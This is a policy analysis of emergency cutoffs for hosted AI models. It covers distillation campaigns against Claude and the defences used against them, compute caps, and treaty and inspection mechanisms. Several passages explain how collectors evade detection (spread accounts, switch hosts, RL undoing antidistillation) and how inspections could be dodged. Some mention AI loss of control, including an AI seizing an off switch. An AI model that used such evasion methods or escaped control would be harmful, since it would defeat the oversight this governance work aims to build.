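| Capability first appeared | Cost per task today | Can the target still use it? |
|---|---|---|
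| This year | $3,000 | No |
| One year ago | $300 | No |
| Two years ago | $30 | Yes |
| Three years ago | $3 | Yes |

Whenever the cutoff comes, the target loses about two years of progress. But a year later, a cutoff can no longer remove the capability that cost $300. If the newest capabilities also become more expensive at launch, as they have recently, they stay withdrawable for longer. A capability that launches at $9,000 per task stays withdrawable for about two and a half years instead of two.

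This arrangement suits some dangers better than others. Against a military rival, a two-year lead may be enough, and a cutoff can preserve it each time. But the capability needed to help an amateur make a biological weapon is roughly fixed, so once it becomes cheap enough to run, withdrawing newer models no longer prevents the harm.

Limits on compute also become less effective as models need fewer tokens for the same task. AISI found that no model could complete its simulated takeover of a corporate network with fewer than 30 million tokens. If that requirement fell as fast as it did on FrontierMath, it would drop to about 3.5 million in eight months. A limit of ten million tokens would therefore stop the attack at first but fail within eight months. The host would have to retest its models and lower the limit regularly, which would make the service worse for other users.

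The target's own compute can grow too. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips to serve agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If the target's stock of chips kept pace and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the amount of work it could do would grow nearly 14-fold a year. A hundredfold gap would then close in about 21 months, compared with more than four years from algorithmic progress alone. Export controls that slowed the growth of the target's stock would lengthen the wait, even if they removed none of its existing chips.

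A compute shortage could raise prices for a while. Epoch AI expects that demand from agents may soon exceed the supply of compute, which would make the best models more expensive and move ordinary users to smaller ones. It also expects those smaller models to catch up quickly with today's best. A shortage would then raise the price of the newest capability but do little to contain older capability.

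A cap on pretraining would probably do little to slow the fall in costs, because most cheap models are small enough to stay well below it. Developers could keep improving them through distillation, better data and more efficient software. The cap would mainly hold back the largest new models, so serving-time compute would become a more important source of the capability that a cutoff could still remove.

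## Can distillation into permanent weights be prevented?

Many of the low-compute models that would still be usable after a cutoff were trained on the outputs of models that take more compute to run. A government that wants to be able to withdraw capability that depends on serving-time compute therefore has to worry about who can train on those outputs. The developer already has them, and outsiders can collect them from a hosted model without permission. Hosts became much better at hindering outsiders during 2026, but almost nothing hinders the developer. A cap on pretraining wouldn't stop either group from training on the outputs.

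### What the companies disclosed

Early in 2026, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed intended to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google said its systems detected it in real time. On 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo to a House committee accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026). According to The News, OpenAI had traced some accounts to DeepSeek employees.

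In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax generated 13 million of these, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000, according to ARY News' *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of massive 'distillation' attack on Claude* (2026).

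The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) are far larger. The totals cover different periods, so the last column below shows the average per day.

| Developer accused | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
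| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and said MiniMax appeared to be gathering them through a shell company.

These counts come from Anthropic's own logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. They also overstate how much training data those companies obtained. Anthropic says Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as its own model's, and saved at least some of them for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up data it had already collected. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the resulting gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company can't say precisely how large they were, according to Fox News'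 *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

The US government supports the accusation, though not always carefully. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to run. The agencies may well be right about the overall pattern, but these details are poor evidence for it.

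The Chinese government rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the claims to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Fox News when it published its February report. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

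Fortune (2026) also describes a dispute over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Tom's Hardware cites a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. The dispute hardly matters for the recall claim, because a host can't switch off a skill in another company's weights, whether or not that company had permission to copy it.

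The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on "significant" data from Fable 5, the model that Anthropic had to withdraw in June. If so, some of Fable 5's ability would survive another suspension. Anthropic also says Zhipu took hacking skills from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3. A US government centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Nobody has shown how much of either model's ability came from distillation.

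### Keeping outsiders from collecting

A host's simplest defence is to hide the reasoning trace, since student models learn more from a full trace than from an answer. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning and gives users a summary. Some collectors still extracted full traces, and Anthropic responded with "preserved thinking", which stops new API accounts from changing what came before the reasoning in a conversation. This also affects honest developers whose software isn't compatible. Anthropic tells them they can drop the affected reasoning for now, but that doing so can significantly increase output tokens.

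Hiding the trace protects less when the answer itself is long. A customer who uses a model to write a program has to receive the program, and an agent's commands and test results also show how it did the task.

Hosts can also check who their customers are and limit how much each may use. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse, and bans accounts that fail to provide it. Limits per account are weaker. A strict limit would have reduced Alibaba's campaign, which averaged about 860 exchanges a day per account at its peak. But one Moonshot network sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six a day for each, and a limit low enough to stop that would make the service unusable.

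The host therefore has to recognise a campaign from the pattern across accounts and the content of requests. Anthropic uses two classifiers, programs that flag attempts to extract reasoning, and reports that they wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. At that rate, a host with 100 million legitimate requests a day could still block up to 100,000 by mistake. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September. This means a customer can pay for the host's error. Anthropic says it has also turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

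Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports "early evidence" that the company's new methods cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%, measured by the number of reasoning tokens that collectors extracted on Anthropic's own platform. KultureGeek points out that nobody has audited this figure independently.

Even a 99% reduction may not be enough. It would have left 1.5 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. DeepSeek trained R1's smaller students on about 800,000 samples, and one team improved a student with only 920 solutions written by R1. Many of the remaining exchanges might be useless, and copying a current frontier system probably requires examples that are longer and more varied than those used to copy R1. Still, Anthropic found that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected.

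Collectors can also go to a host with weaker defences. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable 5's hacking skills after the model's safeguards degraded its attempts, then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's leading model. Protection is therefore only as good as the weakest defences among hosts with comparable models, including hosts in countries that have no interest in helping. No host can stop others from selling transcripts they have already saved.

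The best outside sign that the defences work is a delay at Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), one of the companies they were meant to stop. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. This account comes from a single anonymous source, and the safeguards were only one of several causes. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models with two to three trillion weights.

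Watermarking could help prove that outputs were collected, but it would not stop the collection. At each step, the host's software uses a secret key to choose half of the vocabulary as favoured tokens and makes them slightly more likely. Ordinary text contains about 50% favoured tokens. If 55% of 10,000 tokens are favoured, the excess is 500, ten times the typical chance variation of 50, so coincidence is very unlikely. A student trained on enough watermarked text may pick up the same preference, and an investigator with the key could then test for it, though other training data would dilute the signal. By the time anyone runs the test, the student's weights already exist and may be public.

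### Outputs that teach less

A host can also show its reasoning but change it so that students learn little from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced a way to do this while the model writes. For each possible next token, the software combines the teacher's own preference with an estimate of how much that token would harm a student trained on it:

adjusted score = log p(token) + λ × estimated harm

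The estimate comes from a small model that stands in for the student, and λ sets how strongly the harm counts. Suppose, for illustration, that the teacher gives one word a probability of 50% and another 45%, and that the estimated harm is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. With λ = 0.5, the odds change from 53:47 in favor of the harmless word to 60:40 in favor of the harmful one. Either word would read naturally, but the effects of thousands of such choices add up. In tests on two datasets, students trained on the altered traces did significantly worse than students trained on ordinary traces from an equally accurate teacher.

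Accuracy was too lenient a test of whether the altered traces were still usable. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that the method often produced ungrammatical text, nonsense tokens and repeated loops. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports traces that switched languages partway through an English problem but still ended in the right answer. A customer who reads the reasoning to check the answer would get little from such a trace.

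Researchers have since tried to make the changes less damaging. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the finished trace, targeting "self-talk", filler that means little to a reader but has an outsized effect on training because it is hard for the student to predict. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) keeps the teacher's original reasoning and answer and edits only the version that users see, making its presentation more complicated. Accuracy therefore doesn't suffer, whereas earlier methods often lost accuracy or fluency as their protection got stronger.

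These defences may not last through the rest of a student's training. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested Antidistillation Sampling at three strengths, with a teacher of 1.5 billion weights and a student of half a billion, and found that the defence easily broke after the student went through reinforcement learning. Results from models that small are weak evidence about frontier systems. But a company that can afford to distil a frontier model will usually follow with reinforcement learning, so a defence that fails at that stage gives little protection against the most capable collectors.

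Secretly altering outputs also damages trust. The three US agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected collectors. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that when Anthropic launched Fable 5, it instead passed suspected distillation requests to a weaker model and told the user. It did use invisible safeguards against a different activity, the development of competing frontier models. Within days it apologised and called these safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A falsely suspected customer can complain about a visible refusal but might unknowingly put subtly worse code into service.

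### When the developer distils its own system

Frontier laboratories "routinely distill their own models" to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's February post. A developer doing this has the full reasoning traces it hides from everyone else, the probabilities for every possible next token, and records of which attempts succeeded. It can also use as much compute as it likes on each example. Encryption, identity checks and altered outputs are defenses against outsiders, so they don't prevent a developer from distilling its own models.

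Distillation saves enough computing that developers have reason to do it without any hidden motive. Training a model on one token takes about three times as many operations as having the same model generate one, so distilling a student on four billion tokens takes about as much computing as having it serve 12 billion. A host that serves a trillion tokens a day serves 12 billion in about 17 minutes. If the student needs much less computing to run than the model it replaces, the savings make up for the training almost at once.

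A cooperative developer that hosts a distilled model can withdraw it along with the teacher. Distillation becomes a danger when the developer publishes the smaller model, loses it to theft, or is itself the party that others want to restrain. A state laboratory that had distilled its best system beforehand could keep much of that system's capability with a small fraction of the chips.

### Why a cap on pretraining misses both

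The compute needed to train a model is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For every token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model computes its prediction and four when the software works out how to adjust the weights. Take a student of 32 billion weights and 800,000 samples, as DeepSeek used, and assume that each sample is 5,000 tokens long and that the student sees it once:

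800,000 × 5,000 = 4 × 10⁹ tokens

6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ operations

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is about 130,000 times higher than this run would need. Even with samples ten times longer and three passes through the data, the threshold would still be more than 4,000 times higher. If each H200 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one eight-chip server could finish the original run in just under three days.

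A cap on pretraining compute alone would not count distillation, which is post-training. Extending the cap to all training would change little. If the student had been pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, pretraining would have taken about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 3% of the threshold, and distillation would add only 0.02% to the total.

The cap therefore does not constrain the outsider, who can start with a small pretrained model and collect outputs from a teacher model in another country. It also does not constrain the developer, who can train on outputs generated with its own uncapped serving-time compute.

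### Rules that would count distillation

Lawmakers could count the compute spent on generating the student's training data. The EU AI Act already partly does this, since one of its recitals includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in a model's training compute. But generating the data takes little compute. A teacher that uses 37 billion weights per token, as R1 does, needs about 3 × 10²⁰ operations to write four billion tokens. If the developer keeps only one attempt in ten, generation takes about 3 × 10²¹ operations. Adding the student's training brings the total to about 4 × 10²¹, which is roughly 27,000 times below the threshold.

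A stricter rule would add the teacher's training compute to the student's. A student of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would then cross the threshold at once, which addresses the worry about inherited skill much better. But the rule would also apply to a hospital that trained a small program to sort letters using a thousand of the teacher's answers. Exempting small datasets would help the hospital, but the exemption would have to be very small if 920 good examples can make a difference. Much of the text on the web now comes from AI models, so a developer might not know all its teachers. An outsider who collected outputs secretly would have a strong reason not to declare them.

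A direct limit on post-training has the same problem of scale. To stop the example run, a compute limit would have to be lower than what a university group can use on one server in three days, which would also stop much harmless work. Developers also use post-training to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tight limit could make models less safe. A treaty could instead ban training on the outputs of systems above a certain level, but inspectors would need to know where the training data came from.

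A reporting requirement would be the easiest rule to adopt. Developers could declare which models wrote their training data, how much compute went into each answer and how many of the answers they kept. Inspectors could rerun a random part of a recorded training run and check that the declared data produced the recorded weights. This would expose a false training log, but it wouldn't show which person or model wrote the text. Datasets are also easy to hide, because four billion tokens take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

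US policy since the disclosures has mostly restricted chips rather than training data. In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China and others of industrial-scale distillation, according to ASIS International. In November, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Its Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule will stop companies from avoiding export restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule could delay GLM-5.5, which has roughly three trillion weights, into 2027, according to The Business Times, but it would hardly affect a student model that can be trained on one server. The rule also removed a US export control on model weights, which officials had already said they would not enforce, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

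### Could inspectors recognise data generation?

Any rule that covers a developer's own distillation depends on distinguishing the generation of training data from ordinary service. The chips do the same work in both cases, and the volume wouldn't stand out. A host that generates a trillion tokens a day could produce the whole example dataset in under six minutes.

Serving customers and collecting data for distillation often can't be told apart at the time, because a conversation becomes training data only when somebody decides to use it that way. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved its customers' sessions with its own models and later replayed them through Claude to produce training data. A developer could similarly save the answers its own expensive system gives customers and train on them the same day, without running that system again to generate data.

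Some generation of training data looks different from serving customers. A developer might run the same problem hundreds of times, grade the attempts automatically and send none of them to a customer. Inspectors could compare the tokens a data centre produced with those it billed for and ask about the rest. But developers also run repeated, graded attempts to test their models, and their staff use a lot of unbilled compute for research and programming. To check these explanations, inspectors would have to read confidential logs, which is a lot to ask of a company and perhaps more of a rival state.

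Training is easier to recognise than data generation, because training software repeatedly updates the weights and the chips have to exchange those updates. Inspectors stationed at a large developer could ask to see the data behind every training run, but they would still miss a run on a single server elsewhere.

Inspectors could also test the finished models with small token budgets. If a new model did much better than its predecessor on these tests, with little change in pretraining, the developer might have moved reasoning into the weights. Whatever the cause, inspectors would learn how much capability would remain after throttling, but only for the models that the developer let them see.

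## Would states use a cutoff in a crisis, and would it hold?

A government that can shut off an AI service must still decide whether to do so, usually before it knows how serious the danger is. It also has to consider other governments, because users can switch to a rival country's models and that country may gain from the interruption.

### When is a cutoff worth its cost?

A simple rule is to order a cutoff if

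p × L > C

where p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the loss that the cutoff would avert if it is, and C is the cost of shutting down. The government pays C even if the alarm turns out to be false. The lowest probability at which it should act is therefore C/L.

Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers may be using a hosted model to prepare an attack that would cause $200 billion in damage. A cutoff would avert only half the damage, or $100 billion, because some of them could finish with another model or with outputs they have already saved. The government expects to keep the model off for 20 days. If each day costs the economy $0.5 billion, the total cost of the cutoff, C, is $10 billion, and the government should act when p, the probability that attackers are using the model this way, is above 10%. If businesses come to depend on the model so heavily that each day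 costs $3 billion, C rises to $60 billion and the threshold to 60%.

Whether a warning reaches the threshold depends largely on how often warnings are wrong. Suppose a real emergency occurs in 1% of months, and the monitoring system catches 90% of these but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other months. The chance that an alarm is real is then

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

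A country that depends little on the model should act on this alarm, but a heavily dependent one should not. If better monitoring cut the false alarm rate to 0.5%, the chance that the alarm is real would rise to about 65%, and both countries should act.

A heavily dependent country could also start with a short cutoff. Suppose investigators need two days to find out whether the alarm is real, and the attack can still be stopped at that point. The country pays $6 billion for those two days, and the other $54 billion only if the danger is real:

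p × (100 − 54) > 6, so p > 13%

The 15% alarm is now enough to justify a cutoff, but only if officials restore service promptly after a false alarm. In June 2026, the US government took two weeks to restore access for even a limited group.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, raise the same problem for what they call an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide. They warn that false alarms could be costly and leave open how to balance them against missed emergencies. They also suggest several levels of intervention, so that a government has options between doing nothing and stopping everything. Every false alarm gives users a reason to arrange a substitute, so the next cutoff prevents less harm.

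### What defenders lose

A cutoff would let through some attacks that defenders would have stopped with the model's help. Attackers could keep using the software flaws they had already found, while defenders would still have to fix the ones they had found. Most of the flaws Anthropic had disclosed still had no known patch in early November, and a model could help write the missing patches. But patching seems to be limited more by maintainers' time, so a few weeks without the model might delay it less than one would expect from the size of the backlog. Losing the model would do more harm to live work, such as spotting a fraudulent bank transfer in progress.

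A cutoff has the worst trade-off when a rival state is attacking with AI that it runs itself, because a government that shuts off its domestic services then weakens only its own side.

Exempting defenders would reduce this harm, and the US government did something similar when it first let Mythos 5 return to selected American companies and federal agencies. That did not help defenders abroad. Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI*, a Romanian report that draws on Politico, describes governments and institutions outside the United States, including those of the EU, struggling to get access to Mythos-class models. Every exemption also leaves a working account that attackers have reason to steal.

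### How much do people depend on these models?

The June suspension is a poor test of dependence because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone could have built a business process around it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers, companies and hospitals had lost a model they were studying or testing, according to Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026). That is a much smaller loss than a hospital would suffer if it already used the model to treat patients.

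Other evidence shows that dependence is widespread, but not how much harm an interruption would do. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* cites an EU estimate that the bloc relies on foreign providers for more than 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, a category far broader than AI. Darren Guccione, head of Keeper Security, told ITPro that large companies can afford to use a range of models, while smaller ones are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models. He recommends that companies list the models they use and the processes that rely on each one. Until they do, a government estimating C in a crisis will mostly be guessing.

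In response to the suspension, *Build for the Off Switch* recommends that companies reduce their dependence by designing their software to switch between models and keeping an open-weight model among the fallbacks. It predicts that firms wanting control over their AI will put chips in smaller data centres, factories, hospitals and banks. This would make each firm harder to cut off and the total compute harder for authorities to find. The prediction is plausible, but the commentary has no data on how many firms have done this.

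Raconteur found less enthusiasm among European businesses. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, told the magazine that most still put adoption, productivity and performance ahead of full control over their AI. Its examples include deals that Thales and Telefónica signed with an American cloud company in May. Those deals predate the suspension, so they don't show how firms reacted to it.

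### Stopping alone

How much switching providers weakens a cutoff depends on the danger. If a company's AI system is acting outside the company's control, shutting that system down removes the threat even if every rival stays open. If people are misusing a model, they can take their project to another provider. Even if a country closes all its own providers, these users can switch to foreign ones, and the closed providers may lose customers who don't come back when service resumes.

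*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. These estimates are for a pause in development. A service cutoff would face competition sooner, because rivals can already offer the models they have.

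*The Wrong Lever* argues that repeated cutoffs push users towards open-weight models, which no government can switch off. This is a reasonable concern where users expect more cutoffs, but a single 19-day suspension is weak evidence that many will permanently accept a less capable model.

A unilateral halt can still be a useful first step. Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States could halt its own development and use its lead to negotiate a wider agreement. The sacrifice would help convince other governments that it took the danger seriously. They expect a halt in one country to be unstable in the long term, and note that China would have to stop at the same time if the US lead is small.

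### When would both sides stay off?

Suppose two states face the same danger and each agrees to shut down its AI services. Let L now be the expected loss that a state avoids if both stop, already weighted by probability, and u the share of it that the state still avoids if only the other one stops. A state that secretly keeps running saves the shutdown cost C and also gains g for every day until the other side notices. If that takes t days, staying off is better than cheating when

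(1 − u) × L > C + g × t

With invented values of L = $100 billion, u = 0.4, C = $20 billion and g = $2 billion a day, both states have reason to stay off as long as each would catch the other within 20 days. If dependence on AI raises C to $50 billion, they have to catch cheating within five. (The formula is a little generous to the cheater, which also loses protection once the other side resumes.)

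Reciprocal cutoffs are most stable when the danger threatens everyone, one side shutting down alone does little good, neither side depends heavily on the AI, and cheating is easy to detect. An AI system spreading out of control might meet the first two conditions. A wave of cyberattacks on American companies would not, because China would lose little by keeping its AI services running.

Barnett and Scher also consider a world in which states restrain each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. They think this could be stable only if states can see much of what their rivals are doing. Frontier training is probably easy to see while it takes many thousands of chips. A single server running a finished model is much harder to see, so threats and promises would restrain its owner less.

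States may have some common ground on preparing for AI emergencies. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Xi Jinping told China's Politburo in April 2025 that the country should establish systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks early and responding to emergencies. The paper finds that leading AI developers' safety policies, which include testing models before release and planning safeguards in advance, closely match the preventive stages of China's emergency framework. Each government could therefore start by preparing to shut down its own systems, which is much easier to accept than letting the other side shut them down.

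### The same switch as a threat

The more a country depends on AI services hosted in another country, the more it will concede to keep them. This changes the host's decision rule for cutoffs, because the host can gain from one even when there is no danger to avert, and it loses almost nothing by merely threatening one.

Many European politicians saw the June order this way, although American officials gave national security as their reason. Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5* quotes Gabriel Attal, who leads the French party Renaissance, calling Anthropic America's "Strait of Hormuz", the narrow passage that carries much of the world's oil. It also reports that in August 2025 President Trump raised the possibility of restricting exports of American technology and chips, after repeatedly threatening to retaliate if the EU penalised American companies.

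Other governments had little assurance that the power would be used only in emergencies. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument in Lawfare. He says the June order showed that Washington can shut down a leading model on national security grounds, but no consistent body of law sets out when it should do so or what test it should apply. Without a published standard, a foreign customer can't easily tell whether a shutdown is a response to a genuine emergency or a form of pressure.

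The obvious response to a cutoff is to build domestic capacity. Journal du Net reports that Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wants public bodies to buy from domestic or European suppliers. A European Commission spokesman said the suspension showed that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. Researchers disagree about whether domestic capacity is realistic. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for a joint European effort modelled on Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can match models like Fable 5. He would rather Europe secured access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

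Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen supports Röttger's doubts about competing. He says the French company Mistral has fallen far behind, and that Europe lacks both large data centres and the electricity to run them. A threat of cutoff could therefore remain effective for years. But if Europe and others eventually build their own capacity, a future American cutoff will reach fewer users, even in a real emergency. Governments would also have to coordinate more sites in any joint shutdown.

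A treaty could make coercion less attractive by requiring a host country to cut off its own users too, apart from an agreed list of defenders. The host would then suffer much of the harm itself. The Commission's spokesman asked for something weaker, that emergency measures not discriminate against partners.

### What an emergency agreement would need

The most detailed published model is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would create a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft mainly restricts training and research, and it lets people keep using existing AI services. Several of its provisions would still be useful for a cutoff.

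Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent in computing power or memory, and move it to a declared site. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days. The memory limit works out to 1,280 gigabytes. A server with eight H200 chips can run all of DeepSeek-V3.2 but has only 1,128 gigabytes, so it could stay off the register. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to drop to eight H100s, which would cover that server. They also expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

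In an urgent case, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the training limits, the size of cluster that countries must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would take effect at once and last 30 days. An emergency cutoff needs a similar power over models that people are using lawfully. One way to enforce it is offline licensing, which Al Ramiah and colleagues describe. Each chip gets a fixed budget of operations and stops when the budget runs out. For an H200 doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a one-day budget would be about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. They warn that forged licences could defeat the system, and that versions based on existing firmware would be quick to introduce but vulnerable to skilled attackers. Whoever controlled the licences would also have a powerful means of coercion. Barnett and Scher list protecting an off switch from illegitimate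 takeover as an open problem, including takeover by an AI system to shut off its rivals.

**Agreed triggers.** *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a possible starting point, with five warning levels that begin at normal operation. A treaty could attach a measure to each level, such as sharing evidence at one and suspending a model at another. Misuse by people would need separate triggers.

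Somani and colleagues recommend that developers hold regular exercises and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a crisis called "Robot Insurgency". Exercises like this can train officials to decide whether to use a cutoff, but they don't test whether the cutoff works. To test that, governments would have to turn off real services for an hour or two. They would also learn which hospitals, banks and utilities had no fallback, and so could estimate C better.

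If inspectors can't rule out prohibited uses of a group of chips, the MIRI draft requires the operator to power them down and inspectors or approved devices to keep checking that they stay off. It also allows tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. A power meter outside the building would not be enough to show that every chip is off. One eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, or 0.04% of the 23 megawatts that a large US data centre uses on average, so it could easily go unnoticed among the lights and cooling.

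Showing that chips are off is easier than showing that running chips are harmless. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check whether someone is training a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. This favours full shutdowns over throttling in a treaty between rivals, even though shutdowns cost more.

A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. Other parties could watch the site during that time and search vehicles leaving it, but the chips inside could keep working. One server could finish a 50-million-token hacking run in about 14 hours. The decision to inspect would also require consensus on an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection on its own territory, and the other would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies.

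A treaty would need rules for restoring service after a cutoff. The draft's emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. If a cutoff worked the same way, one country could end it by refusing to renew it, even if the danger remained. If restarting required approval, one country could keep the other's services off indefinitely. A treaty might restore service to hospitals and other essential users first, then to everyone else on both sides at the same time. It would also have to settle what happens to a dangerous model's weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical crisis in which countries shut down an AI system and delete every copy. Deletion prevents a restart, but it also destroys evidence and can't be undone after a false alarm.

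A pretraining-only cap would provide some of these arrangements, because countries would need a way to check the cap. The main differences are these:

| Measure | To enforce a pretraining-only cap | To enforce an emergency cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Site register | Can concentrate on large clusters | Has to include single servers |
| Slow connections between chips | Hinder large training runs | Leave most serving unaffected |
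| Chip licences | Limit the operations available for training | Work only if the issuer can refuse lawful users |
| Inspection within 24 hours | Usually fast enough, since large runs take weeks | Too slow for short tasks |
| Power-off order | Can depend on suspected illegal training | Has to cover lawful serving |
| Triggers and rehearsals | Not needed | Needed, but states could agree on them separately |

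Slow connections may also be becoming less useful for the cap. Scher and colleagues suggest using them to allow serving while blocking training, based on 2025 methods. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite DeepMind research in which distributed training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and produced comparable models.

### Relying on cutoffs or preventing the capability

Cutoffs let people benefit from AI until there is evidence of danger. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training, so limits on training strict enough to prevent dangerous models will also prevent useful ones. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than DeepSeek used for V3. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up beneficial capabilities and America's lead, and that governments are not yet willing to adopt it. The public may be more favourable.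 Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 poll in which half of US adults said AI development should pause.

The case for prevention is that a cutoff may come too late or fail. Scher and colleagues argue that countries need to stop before anyone has trained a system capable of catastrophe. Once such a system exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training, and they expect controls on use to be more invasive. A cutoff also has to work in every crisis. If each cutoff has a 90% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all five succeed in five crises is 59% (0.9⁵). Growing dependence on AI would also make governments slower to act.

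Prevention also has to keep working as AI training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so their 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years. They would therefore also restrict research that makes AI more efficient, though they admit that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea.

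A cutoff can interrupt a long harmful operation that needs a lot of compute, if someone notices it in time. It offers little protection when a few answers are enough to cause harm, as they might be for someone trying to make a biological weapon. To prevent that, countries would have to keep the capability out of widely available models.

A pretraining-only cap would not achieve that, because developers could still add capability through post-training. The stricter MIRI draft bans post-training runs above 10²³ operations on existing models and requires approval for any training run above 10²². But the example distillation run worked out earlier would use about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, so it would not need approval.
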